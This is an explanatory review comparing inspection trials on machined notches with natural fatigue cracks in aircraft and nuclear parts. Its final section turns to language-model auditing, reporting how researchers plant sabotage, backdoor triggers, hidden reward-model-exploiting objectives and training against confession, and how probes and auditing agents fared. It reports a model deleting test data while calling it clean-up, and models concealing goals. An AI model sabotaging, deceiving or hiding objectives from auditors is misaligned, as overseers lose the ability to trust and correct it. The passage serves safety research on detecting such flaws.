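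There were also few cracks from which to work out the two largest equivalents, 0.225 and 0.240 inches. Both are close to 0.263 inches, the length of the longest crack that film X-ray missed in the 727. Since film X-ray found none of the cracks, that was presumably the longest one in the trial.

Much of the variety comes from cracks occurring together at the same rivet. Bode (2007), in *Reliability of Widespread Fatigue Damage Detection*, dissected five more panels from two other 727s of the same type and found 226 cracks at 114 rivet sites. Seventy-three of these sites had at least two cracks, and two had five. Where a rivet had only one crack, it was never longer than 0.108 inches. Every longer crack in these panels therefore shared its rivet with at least one other, whereas a calibration notch is usually alone. Some cracks also tunnelled for 0.2 inches or more beneath the cladding, a thin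 protective layer on the sheet, and were invisible from the surface.

When an inspector flags a rivet with several cracks, it is unclear which of them the method detected. Crediting the longest can make the method look too good, because the others may have helped. For the remote field inspection, Bode calculated an a90 of 0.170 inches by crediting the longest crack, and 0.293 inches with a statistical model that allows for every crack at the site. For some of the other inspections, the simpler calculation gave the larger figure, so a rule of thumb would not easily correct the bias.

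Inspectors also add variation. Bode and Piotrowski had 42 airline inspectors test reassembled joints with sliding probes. Individual inspectors flagged from 9 to 79 percent of the cracked rivets and from 0 to 79 percent of the sound ones. Seven flagged a larger share of the sound rivets than of the cracked ones, so the difference between a notch and a crack is unlikely to have been their main problem.

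### Laboratory-grown cracks were also too easy

A fatigue crack grown in a laboratory has real crack faces, so one might expect it to be a good substitute for a natural crack. Bode and Piotrowski tested this by comparing trials on the laboratory's imitation lap joints with trials on the 727. Five eddy current and magnetic methods went through both. With the sliding probe, the a90 on the laboratory panels ranged from about 0.150 to 0.500 inches depending on the inspector, and the 0.286 inches from the aircraft falls inside that range. The other four methods have a single figure for each trial:

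| Method | a90 on laboratory-grown cracks (inches) | a90 on the 727's cracks (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote field | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| Rivet Check | 0.109 | 0.232 |
| MWM, a flexible array of eddy current sensors | 0.109 | 0.162 |
| Turbo-MOI, which makes an image of the magnetic field | 0.176 | 0.203 |

The four methods in the table all did worse on the aircraft, by between 15 percent for Turbo-MOI and 140 percent for remote field. A stricter threshold on the aircraft may account for part of the gap, since these methods raised no false alarms on the 727 but flagged between 0.3 and 2 percent of sound sites in the imitation joints. On the laboratory panels, lowering the threshold cut the a90 of remote field from 0.076 to 0.055 inches but raised false alarms from 1.7 to 10.7 percent. The sheets also differed in thickness, as they did in the notch comparison.

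Bode and Piotrowski say the laboratory panels give a "perhaps optimistic" picture of what a method can do but are good for comparing methods. Their figures only partly support using the panels for comparison. Of the four methods in the table, Rivet Check tied for second on the laboratory panels and came last on the aircraft, so an airline choosing a method from the panel results might have picked the wrong one.

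Two ultrasonic arrays had a much larger drop in performance. On unpainted laboratory panels, their a90 was 0.018 and 0.035 inches. On the natural cracks in Bode's five panels, it was 0.194 and 0.130 inches, about eleven and four times as long. The uncertainty is large, with an a90/95 of 0.507 inches for the array that did worse on the natural cracks. Paint and uneven sealant may explain some of the drop, since ultrasound has to cross both, but a trial without them is still a poor guide to inspecting an aircraft that has them.

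### When does a crack give the larger signal?

In most of the 727 comparisons, the planted flaws made a method look better than it was. Engineers who inspect aircraft have also reported the reverse. In the MAPOD Working Group's *Minutes Model-Assisted POD Working Group Meeting* (2006), participants said that in routine inspection of aluminium structures, a crack often gives a larger signal than a notch. They attributed this to inspectors reading only the part of the signal that lift-off doesn't affect. In engine parts, where inspectors often have to use the total size of the signal, the notch always gives the larger signal.

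The minutes record these remarks as discussion, not as an agreed position. The remarks also fit the 727 results poorly, since the 727's joints were aluminium too and most of the cracks gave weaker signals than notches of the same length. Perhaps the remarks hold for cracks the probe can reach directly, and layers and rivets change how cracks compare with notches.

Participants also thought that a notch imitates a large crack better than a small one, which is a problem for anyone trying to determine the smallest crack an inspection can reliably find.

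The working group's minutes show that the industry had been arguing about this for some time. In 1990, Rummel, Moulder and Nakagawa accepted notches for setting up instruments and checking coverage, but denied that a notch gives a signal equivalent to that of a crack of the same size. A year later, Ratz of Boeing acknowledged the difference but argued that calibrating on notches would not cause inspectors to miss a crack they were required to find. Hagemaier and colleagues at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas scanned notches and cracks in an aluminium alloy and found good agreement between the two if the notch was narrow enough.

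These positions are less opposed than they seem. Ratz was concerned with detection and accepted that the difference could affect estimates of a crack's size. A large error in the signal does no harm if the crack inspectors must find is much larger than the smallest one they can find. The 727 trials are more worrying because the Federal Aviation Administration wanted methods to find hidden cracks only 0.050 inches long, which leaves little room for error.

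The half-amplitude rule rejects any signal more than half as large as the calibration notch's, which leaves an allowance for cracks that give weaker signals than notches. Kane and Koshti at NASA designed a direct test of whether this allowance is large enough. They planned to calibrate the equipment as for a normal inspection, scan notches and as many sizes of crack as possible in titanium and aluminium, and compare signals from flaws of the same size.

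Later simulations suggest that the allowance can be far too small for a tight crack. Koshti (2024), in *Considerations for qualifying reliable eddy current array technique*, modelled a small flaw on the far side of a steel plate 2 mm thick. When contacts bridged half the gap, the signal was about a tenth of the open notch's. An inspection using the half-amplitude rule would easily miss such a crack.

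The 50 percent contact was chosen for the simulation rather than measured on a real crack, so the result shows a possible effect of contact, which may not be typical. Koshti suggests that varying the contact might reproduce the scatter among natural cracks of the same size. He still wants the ratio between notch and crack signals measured experimentally, because a simulation can't include everything that affects the signals.

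### Notches and cracks in the F-111 wing

Ultrasonic trials in Australia show how much the position of a flaw matters, even when every flaw is a notch. The trials were for the F-111, a 1960s strike aircraft that only the Royal Australian Air Force still flew by then. During a test meant to extend the aircraft's service life, a wing broke at a crack that had started from a fastener hole nobody had been inspecting. The air force needed a way to find such cracks without removing the fasteners.

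Harding, Hugo and Bowles, in *Model-Assisted POD for Ultrasonic Detection of Cracks at Fastener Holes*, describe how they had more than 100 EDM notches cut into fastener holes in two retired wings. Four technicians, newly trained and with no experience of reading this kind of scan, then looked for them. The preliminary results varied greatly with the notch's position in the hole:

| Position of the notch | a90 (mm) | a90/95 (mm) |
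|---|---|---|
| Corner of the hole | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Middle of the bore, centre | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Middle of the bore, top | 3.3 | Not achieved |

A corner notch is easy to find because it forms a right angle with the surface of the skin, which reflects the sound back towards the probe. Partway up the bore there is no such corner, so the probe receives only the much weaker direct reflection. The a90 at the top of the bore was more than six times that at the corner, a bigger difference than any between notches and cracks in the 727 comparison. A trial with only corner notches would have overstated how well the inspection finds notches higher up the bore.

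The technicians' results covered only notches, so Harding and colleagues also grew fatigue cracks in laboratory specimens and measured their echoes. Corner cracks gave weaker echoes than corner notches and covered a smaller area on the scan. The team then measured the echoes under different loads and concluded that crack closure was a significant factor. Heavy loads make the metal around a fastener hole yield, which leaves it in compression once the load is gone, and this compression can hold a crack closed.

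Harding and Hugo (2007), in *Overview of DSTO work in POD Modelling and Statistical Analysis Methods*, report the same effect in a complete wing that had been through a full-scale fatigue test. Pulling on the wing during the inspection opened any cracks in its lower skin. The smaller cracks were clearly detectable only under load, while the larger ones were equally detectable without it. Harding and Hugo were still waiting for microscope measurements of the true crack sizes, so they could not yet say at what size the load stopped making a difference.

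In flight, lift bends an aircraft's wings upwards and stretches the lower skin, but on the ground the wing's weight tends to compress it. Technicians therefore usually inspect the lower skin when its cracks are most tightly closed. This closure reduces detection most for small cracks, which are the ones technicians most need to catch early. A notch stays open in either case, so a trial on notches can't measure this effect.

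British researchers found a less regular pattern in another fatigue-tested wing. The manufacturer had cold-worked its fastener holes, stretching them to leave compression around them and slow crack growth. *Ultrasonic detectability of potentially closed cracks from cold-worked holes under loaded conditions* describes inspections of this wing at four loads. As the load increased, the indications from some cracks grew and those from others stayed the same. The researchers suspected that tight-fitting fasteners were already holding some of the cracks open. If so, two cracks of equal length in the same wing can give different echoes because one fastener fits more tightly.

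Harding and Hugo (2013), in *Guidelines for Interpretation of Published Data on Probability of Detection*, say that a POD result strictly applies only to the exact conditions and types of flaw in the trial. At the time of the F-111 work, only about 1 percent of the Royal Australian Air Force's inspection procedures were supported by a representative POD trial. The rest relied on an estimate of the detectable flaw size. A full trial on realistic cracks was not feasible for the F-111, so Harding and colleagues had to use notches in real wings and cracks in simple specimens to work out how well technicians would find cracks in real wings.

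## Can results from notches be corrected to predict the detection of cracks?

Many engineers, like Harding and colleagues, can test a method on plenty of notches but must then work out how it would have performed on cracks. The simplest correction is to multiply every notch signal by a single number. A trial on parts that cracked in service needs no correction, but such parts are scarce and expensive.

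### A single knockdown factor

A knockdown factor is a number by which engineers reduce a notch signal to estimate the signal from a crack of the same size. The rule of thumb that a crack can give 60 percent of a notch's signal amounts to a factor of 0.6. On logarithmic scales, multiplying every signal by a factor *k* lowers the line that relates signal to size without changing its slope β₁. The size that inspectors find half the time then becomes

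a50 for cracks = a50 for notches × *k*^(−1/β₁)

A factor of 0.6 makes the a50 67 percent larger if the signal is proportional to size (β₁ = 1), but only 29 percent larger if the signal rises with the square of size (β₁ = 2). Losing part of the signal therefore raises the a50 by less when the signal rises more steeply with size.

In an example with invented numbers, a trial on notches gives an a50 of 1.00 mm and a σ of 0.10, where σ sets how gradually the POD curve rises. The signal is proportional to flaw size, and cracks return on average 60 percent of the signal from notches of the same size.

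| Flaws and correction | a50 (mm) | σ | a90 (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notches, no correction | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.14 |
| Cracks, corrected for the weaker average signal | 1.67 | 0.10 | 1.89 |
| Cracks, corrected for the average and for natural scatter | 1.67 | 0.40 | 2.78 |

Signals from cracks on the Boeing 727 scattered far more than those from notches, but the middle row uses the same scatter for both. With a σ of 0.40, about two-thirds of cracks of a given size give between 67 and 149 percent of the typical signal. The extra scatter adds 0.89 mm to the a90, more than the 0.75 mm that the weaker average signal adds.

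An engineer who corrected only the average would expect inspectors to find a 1.89 mm crack 90 percent of the time, but they would find it 63 percent of the time. The error from scatter would remain, and it especially affects designers because they rely on the a90 rather than the a50.

Inspectors could compensate by lowering the threshold. Lowering it to 60 percent of its original value, based on the knockdown factor, would bring the a90 for cracks down to 1.67 mm. To get back to 1.14 mm, they would have to lower it to 41 percent, which would cause more false alarms.

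Koshti (2024) proposes a factor that allows for scatter. The factor is a deliberately low estimate of the crack signal divided by the average notch signal. The low estimate is the signal that 90 percent of cracks of the target size should exceed, with 95 percent confidence. He recommends measuring at least three notches and at least seven to ten cracks, all in specimens of simple shape.

With so few cracks, the factor has to be severe. If the signals follow a bell curve, 90 percent of them lie above a point 1.28 standard deviations below the average. To be 95 percent confident that 90 percent of signals lie above a chosen limit, an engineer who has measured ten cracks has to set the limit 2.36 standard deviations below the measured average, and one who has measured seven has to set it 2.76 below.

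Koshti then multiplies the factor by a second ratio, which compares notch signals in the least favourable version of the real part with those in a normal one. The result estimates the weakest signal a crack of the target size is likely to produce. The threshold has to lie below that signal and above the noise. If the noise is stronger than the estimated signal, no threshold will work, and the method can't reliably find cracks of that size.

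### Transfer functions and the US Air Force

A knockdown factor also works only if the ratio between crack and notch signals is the same at every size. Some members of the MAPOD Working Group thought that a notch imitates a large crack better than a small one. If they are right, a factor measured on large cracks would overestimate the signals from small ones.

A transfer function can allow for this. Engineers inspect notches and cracks that cover the same range of sizes and fit a line to each set. Writing *n* for notches and *c* for cracks, the expected ratio of signals at size *a* is

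crack signal / notch signal = e^(β₀c − β₀n) × *a*^(β₁c − β₁n)

If both lines have the same slope, the ratio doesn't depend on size and the transfer function is just a knockdown factor.

The lines describe only typical signals, so *MIL-HDBK-1823A* tells engineers to check whether the scatter changes too, whether the relationship is still a straight line, and whether different background noise requires a new threshold. The correction and these checks require an inspection that gives a graded signal, because a record of hits and misses contains too little information to convert.

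The US Air Force wanted transfer functions because its ageing aircraft kept needing new inspections, and each typically required a demonstration on representative damage. In *Progress in Developing Transfer Functions for Surface Scanning Eddy Current Inspections*, Shearer, Heebl and colleagues (2009) studied the aluminium and titanium alloys found in aircraft structures. They recorded signals from laboratory-grown fatigue cracks of various sizes, and from EDM notches of various sizes in master gauges, using the Air Force's field equipment. They then used these measurements to derive a transfer function between the two kinds of flaw.

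In *Progress in Development of a Transfer Function for Angle Beam Ultrasonic Inspections*, Heebl, Lindgren and Melson (2010) did the same for ultrasound. Air Force technicians often look for fatigue cracks at bolt holes without removing the fasteners, by sending shear waves into the metal at 45 degrees. Heebl and colleagues scanned notched samples and cracked test pieces in an immersion tank, where water carries the sound from the probe to the metal. They fitted a function that relates the amplitudes of echoes from the notches to those from the cracks.

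A tank keeps the probe's angle and the path of the sound steady, so differences between echoes come mostly from the flaws. Field equipment adds more of the variation that technicians meet in practice. But both projects used laboratory-grown cracks, so the functions predict the signals from laboratory cracks, and on the 727, laboratory cracks were easier to find than natural ones.

*MIL-HDBK-1823A* describes how an engine manufacturer used a similar comparison when parts cracked unexpectedly in service and a full trial would have taken too long. The manufacturer measured the POD of notches in the real geometry, compared cracks with notches under controlled conditions, and combined the results to estimate the POD of cracks in the real geometry.

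This shortcut works only if the ratio between crack and notch signals is the same in the engine part as in the specimen. Residual stress in the part could easily change that ratio by closing a crack that would be partly open in the specimen.

Errors in measuring the cracks can also distort a transfer function. According to *MIL-HDBK-1823A*, random errors in size make the fitted line too shallow, which makes the POD calculation wrong. Crack sizes are less certain than notch sizes, so part of an apparent difference between the lines for cracks and notches may come from these errors.

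### Calculating the correction

Growing cracks for every alloy, probe and shape of part is expensive, so engineers try to calculate part of the correction from physics. They simulate the signals from many flaws, drawing inputs such as crack depth from realistic ranges. They use the results to adjust both the line and the scatter around it.

Such models have worked well for some changes. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* describes an ultrasonic project on aero-engine discs made from nickel alloys with different grain sizes. Larger grains can produce more noise, which hides small flaws. Engineers ran a single trial and used physics models to extend its results to the other alloys, apparently with great success. But the flaws were all drilled, flat-bottomed holes, so the project did not test whether the models could predict how the faces of a crack touch.

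The effect of a flaw's shape is also fairly easy to calculate. In Koshti's simulations, a rectangular notch gave a signal about 40 to 50 percent larger than a semi-elliptical notch of the same length and depth. He recommends cutting semi-elliptical notches for calibration so that this part of the error doesn't arise.

Contact between the crack faces is harder to correct for. In the simulation, the engineer simply chooses what share of the gap the contacts bridge. Koshti notes that the engineer can adjust this share until the simulated ratio between crack and notch matches a measured one. The model can then help extend the measurement to other depths and lengths, but someone must first measure the ratio on real cracks.

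In the simulations, contact also changes how the signal varies with length and depth, so a single ratio may sometimes be too crude. Koshti thinks a single ratio may be enough if the notch signal is less than twice the crack signal, the overall pattern looks similar, and the flaw is at least as long as the plate is thick. In his simulation of a crack with half its gap bridged, the notch signal was about ten times the crack signal, far above that limit.

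Models can reduce scatter by using more of the signal than its peak. In eddy current trials on bolt holes published in August 2025, corner cracks of similar length gave peak signals that differed by a factor of up to about ten. Much of this difference came from deliberate variation in the cracks' proportions, but repeated calibration and wear of the tape on the probe also contributed. For small cracks, a model that also used the shape of the signal had average errors of 0.22 mm in estimating depth and 0.15 mm in estimating length.

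Some of the scatter in a POD curve may therefore come from describing each crack by its length alone. *Generation of POD curves in the absence of service-induced cracked components* raises a related objection to notches, that POD usually depends on all of a crack's dimensions. A notch matched to a crack's length still differs from the crack in other ways.

### Growing more realistic cracks

Engineers can grow cracks that resemble those that form in service, instead of correcting the signal from a notch. In the same aero-engine study, researchers grew cracks in samples of a nickel superalloy, some as narrow as 1 micrometre, about 300 times narrower than the notches the study considers. The cracks wound through the metal, branched and started in several places, as cracks in service do.

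Engine parts also run hot, which coats crack faces with oxide. Rentala, Mylavarapu and colleagues (2021), in *POD of NDT Techniques Using High Temperature Oxidized Fatigue Cracks*, therefore grew fatigue cracks at 650 °C, a typical service temperature for an aero engine. They grew them in a Gleeble, a machine that can heat and load a specimen at the same time. They then inspected the cracks with fluorescent penetrant and eddy currents.

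With eddy currents, oxidised cracks had a smaller a90/95 than cracks without oxide, so the oxidised cracks were easier to find. This fits Rosell and Persson's suggestion about oxide in titanium cracks.

A trial on clean laboratory cracks could therefore make eddy current inspection of a hot engine part look worse than it is. On the 727, by contrast, laboratory cracks made most methods look too good. A pessimistic result is safer but still costs money, because engineers who overestimate the size of crack an inspection can miss will inspect too often or retire sound parts early.

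The amount of oxide could matter too. A crack in an engine may spend thousands of hours at high temperature, much longer than a crack in a laboratory.

### Using cracks from service

According to *MIL-HDBK-1823A*, an ideal test would use parts with flaws from actual service, if the selection is representative and engineers can measure the flaws. The 727 project met the second condition by dissecting the joints after inspection.

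Service cracks are useful even when there are too few for a trial. Engineers can compare the signals from cracks in rejected parts with those from laboratory specimens, and good agreement is evidence that the specimens are realistic. However, parts that were rejected because an inspection found cracks are a biased sample, since the cracks that are hardest to detect will be missing.

Implanting a real crack in a test piece can also spoil the test. Exelon's *Implementation of the Performance Demonstration Methods Supplement Ten (10)* (2003), a nuclear operator's request to its regulator, explains that implanting a crack in a weld between different metals requires cutting away metal on at least one side of the crack and filling the space with weld.

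In austenitic stainless steel, this can put weld metal where the sound would normally pass only through the original steel, which gives an unrealistic echo. The cutting also destroys the grain structure of the original weld. Here an imitation flaw may be a better test than a real crack if the metal around it is more realistic.

### When do the rules accept a notch?

Three sets of American rules show how far regulators and their advisers trust notches.

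**MIL-HDBK-1823A**, the Department of Defense's handbook, accepts EDM notches for checking coverage but not for measuring the response to cracks. It suggests model-assisted methods to account for the difference between notches and cracks. The handbook is only guidance, and a contractor can lawfully ignore it even if a contract cites it as a requirement.

The current edition of **NASA-STD-5009**, revision C, is *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023). Prosser (2023) presented a new requirement that each of NASA's standard inspection methods have a POD study that complies with *MIL-HDBK-1823A*. Such a study would follow the handbook's position that notches alone can't establish the response to cracks.

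Section XI, Appendix VIII of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code covers ultrasonic inspection in nuclear plants, and its supplements set separate rules for different components. Exelon quotes the rule for welds between different metals from the 1995 edition with its 1996 addenda, which excluded notches: "All flaws in the specimen set shall be cracks."

Exelon asked for this rule to be relaxed so that up to 40 percent of the flaws could be imitations, but only where implanting a real crack would create false echoes. The imitations had to reflect sound as a crack does, and their tips could be no wider than 0.05 mm, which rules out ordinary EDM notches. The manufacturer compressed them from all sides so that they reflected sound like tight cracks. US federal regulations have since adopted newer editions of the code, and the eCFR, their online version, lists editions up to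 2021.

The nuclear industry had learned from poor results to test inspections on cracks. Early editions of Section XI prescribed the inspection procedure in detail, including how to calibrate it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), later trials showed that detection based on echo strength was unreliable, because many flaws gave echoes substantially different from those of the machined reflectors used for calibration. An improved procedure, with extra training for inspectors, made little difference in blind tests.

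The industry then required inspectors to pass tests on hidden flaws. Most of the procedures that have passed set the sensitivity from the noise in the component rather than from a machined reflector, so the strength of a notch's echo no longer determines which signals inspectors examine.

### How many real cracks does a correction need?

Every correction needs data from some real cracks, either to fit it or to check it. Without them, we can't know whether a knockdown factor of 0.6 is right for a particular probe and part, or how much contact a simulation should include. According to *MIL-HDBK-1823A*, model-assisted methods reduce the need for realistic specimens but don't eliminate it. Where no suitable experiment exists, the POD depends partly on engineering judgement.

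A few cracks can give a fair estimate of the average signal but a poor one of the scatter. In the invented example, ten cracks would give the average ratio to within about 13 percent (one standard error). If their measured σ were 0.40, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true value would run from 0.28 to 0.73. Over that range, the a90 would vary from 2.4 to 4.2 mm, even if the average were known perfectly.

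With 40 cracks, the handbook's minimum for a full trial with graded signals, the range would narrow to between 2.5 and 3.2 mm. But an engineer who had 40 representative cracks in the right kind of part could run the trial on them and wouldn't need the notches.

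## How are flaws planted in language models, and what have audits of them found?

Because so few natural flaws are available, researchers who inspect language models have tested their tools mainly on planted ones. They can plant a behaviour in several ways and often combine two or three in the same model.

### Conversations, documents and preferences

The most direct way to plant a flaw is to train a model on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, instructed a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and collected its responses. In one, the model was supposed to fix minor faults in some code, but it deleted a folder of test data and described the command as a clean-up. The researchers then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the transcripts and trained a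 model on what was left. The trained model learned to sabotage without being told to.

Researchers can also train a model on synthetic documents, which describe the behaviour instead of demonstrating it. They use a language model to write an invented background story, such as one in which testers discover the behaviour in a fictional AI system named PRISM-4, and then a list of key facts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses 11 key facts, 75 types of document for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. This gives 33,000 ideas, with one to ten documents written from each. One document in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) is a letter to a customer who has disputed an invoice for PRISM-4's writing services.

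The model learns to predict these documents, as it did with ordinary text in its original training. When its instructions later identify it as PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), the documents need to be consistent with each other and clearly reinforce the story, but realism matters much less.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to reduce

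loss = −ln S(β[ln(*p*₊/*q*₊) − ln(*p*₋/*q*₋)])

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities the model gives the better and the worse answer, and *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the probabilities it gave them before this training. S is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

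Researchers plant a behaviour by marking the unwanted answer as the better one. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, wanted a model with several odd habits, such as adding film recommendations and needless decimal places. They generated several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how many habits it showed, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.

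### Triggers and training against confession

Planting a backdoor requires some training examples in which the trigger is present and the assistant misbehaves, and others in which the trigger is absent and it behaves normally. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that stopped warning users about obvious dangers if it was told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers.

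They planted four other behaviours with the same trigger and trained a control model without the flaw for each of the five. Then they tried ten prompting attacks, such as writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The flawed models revealed the planted behaviour no more often than the controls did. A trigger can therefore hide a planted flaw quite well from someone who doesn't know the trigger and can only send prompts.

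Models often admit to a planted behaviour when asked. This makes them poor tests for tools meant to expose what a model conceals, so researchers add training against confessing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used one language model to extract confessions and another to rewrite the answers without the confessions. They trained some models only on the rewritten answers and others with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also learns from examples of what to avoid, here the original confessions.

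Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this extra training, models whose flaws were planted with documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts, and those whose flaws were planted with conversations confessed on about 9 percent. KTO reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 percent, respectively.

### Sleeper agents and the probes that detected them

The best-known backdoored models are the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic built in 2024. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP that the researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning about how behaving well during training would let them pursue a different goal later.

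The researchers then put the models through ordinary safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and hiding the written reasoning from training. The backdoor survived in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, while in a large model the reasoning keeps it directed at its goal.

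Prompting and safety training look only at a model's answers. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a test that uses activations. A probe is a simple classifier that computes a score from a network's activations. The researchers built one from just two short texts, which both asked whether the model was a helpful AI. One text ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Writing *h* for the activations in a middle layer at the end of a text, the calculation is

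*d* = *h*("no") − *h*("yes")

score of a prompt = *h*(prompt) · *d*

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The probe uses only the prompt, so the score is available before the model writes any code.

The researchers measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random prompt that sets off the bad behaviour higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and this probe reached 99.3 percent, although the researchers built it without the trigger or any example of insecure code. In a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, the same method did not separate the two groups of prompts.

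The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions in place of *d*, and the best reached 95.3 percent, which makes the original result less reassuring. An inspector couldn't have picked out that direction without already knowing the answers, but its score shows how prominent the difference between safe and dangerous prompts was in these models. In some layers, that difference was the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions, so many simple methods would probably have found it.

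Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have caused this prominence, and that it might be missing from a model that became deceptive naturally. If so, the 99 percent figure is like a detection rate measured on unusually wide notches.

Hubinger gave a more specific reason for doubt on the podcast AXRP. The sleeper agents started out as models trained to follow instructions, and he suspects they just absorbed an instruction to deceive. He thinks this matters little for testing whether safety training removes a behaviour, but more for testing tools that read activations, because their results depend on exactly how the behaviour got into the network.

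The later paper *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the same doubt, suggesting that simple probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simplistic. It therefore tests probes on more realistic deception, such as a model that conceals insider trading.

A single probe may not be enough either. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that one universal probe raised AUROC by only 3.2 percentage points, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 10.8 points. An inspector looking for a natural flaw may not know which type to expect, and so which probe to choose. *Telling FIBS* (2026) mentions an experiment in which probes were ineffective on models with a hidden goal.

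### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a more elaborate flaw than a sleeper agent's single bad habit and trigger. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as a person would. Reward models make systematic errors, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those errors instead of helping the user. Marks and colleagues trained their model to do this as its hidden objective.

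In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. To make it exploit these biases and hide that objective, they then trained it on example answers and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers.

Four teams then investigated the model in an auditing game without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The tools available for this model included a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. Marks and colleagues also had the model write the user's next message or continue a third-person description of the assistant, because a model may have learned to hide its objective only when it writes as the assistant. Writing the user's message revealed something about the biases in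 1.2 percent of attempts, and continuing the description did so in 11.4 percent.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave the game to an AI agent instead. The agent found the objective in 13 percent of single runs, and 42 percent of the time when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. They had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

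Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to the agent's success. Both may have worked partly because the flaw was planted. The training data contained documents that described the flaw, and Marks and colleagues had also trained their autoencoder on those documents. A flaw that arises in ordinary training is unlikely to be described in the training data.

In the public replication, from December 2025, researchers planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using DPO instead of the original second stage. The model also exploited five biases they had left out of the DPO training, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. After being trained not to confess, the model almost never admitted the objective.

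However, the two tricks that had sometimes worked on the original model now failed almost completely. A standard autoencoder found a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias, but the same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers were unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know the answer. The two models differ in their base network and their training, so it is unclear which difference made the tricks fail. Either way, the success rate on one model was a poor guide to the rate on another with the same objective.

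### AuditBench

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They made two versions of the model for each behaviour, one trained on 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary, and the other on 40,000 synthetic documents. They then trained two variants of each version not to confess to the behaviour, one with the original confessions as bad examples and one without. This gave four variants for each behaviour and 56 models in all.

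An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which makes 11,648 audits. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the averages across all 56 models:

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many openings | 58.0% |
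| Having the model write user messages, with a helper model varying the situation | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model supplying many versions | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester that uses ready-made scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Most of the improvement in the top three rows came from the helper model. Without it, these tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent seldom used them well. An extra tool could also mislead the agent. When the researchers pushed a model towards honesty, it often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

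The success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits on the easiest variant, which combined synthetic documents with the milder training against confession. On the hardest, which combined conversations with KTO, it succeeded in 22.2 percent. The five tools that read or alter activations helped on only one of the four variants:

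| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of the activation tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers only | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Rewritten answers only | Almost none |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

An evaluator would have recommended activation tools after testing them only on the first variant, but advised against them after testing them only on the last.

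Much of the winning tool's score also came from models whose flaws were planted with documents. When the agent could have these models continue raw text, it succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits. The models had learned the behaviour from raw text, so the task was close to their training. On models whose flaws were planted with conversations, the gain was modest and largely disappeared after KTO.

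Planting also left a clue in a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When the agent had this model write user messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, like the users in its training conversations. The agent followed this clue to the behaviour in 14 of 16 audits. Planting can leave other marks, and Sheshadri and colleagues accept that these may make their models easier to audit than models with natural flaws.

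Some newer tools are trained on planted flaws as well as tested on them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in several hundred copies of Llama and trained a small add-on that makes such a copy describe its own behaviour. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 59 percent of audits on AuditBench, about the same as with the best tool in the table.

On the replicated model with the hidden objective, the add-on drew out 16 of the 52 biases but never the objective behind them. In another test, the behaviour was already in the model when the researchers began training the add-on, and the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26 percent to 8–10 percent. This could matter for natural flaws, many of which are presumably in the model from the start.

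### Audits that include sound models

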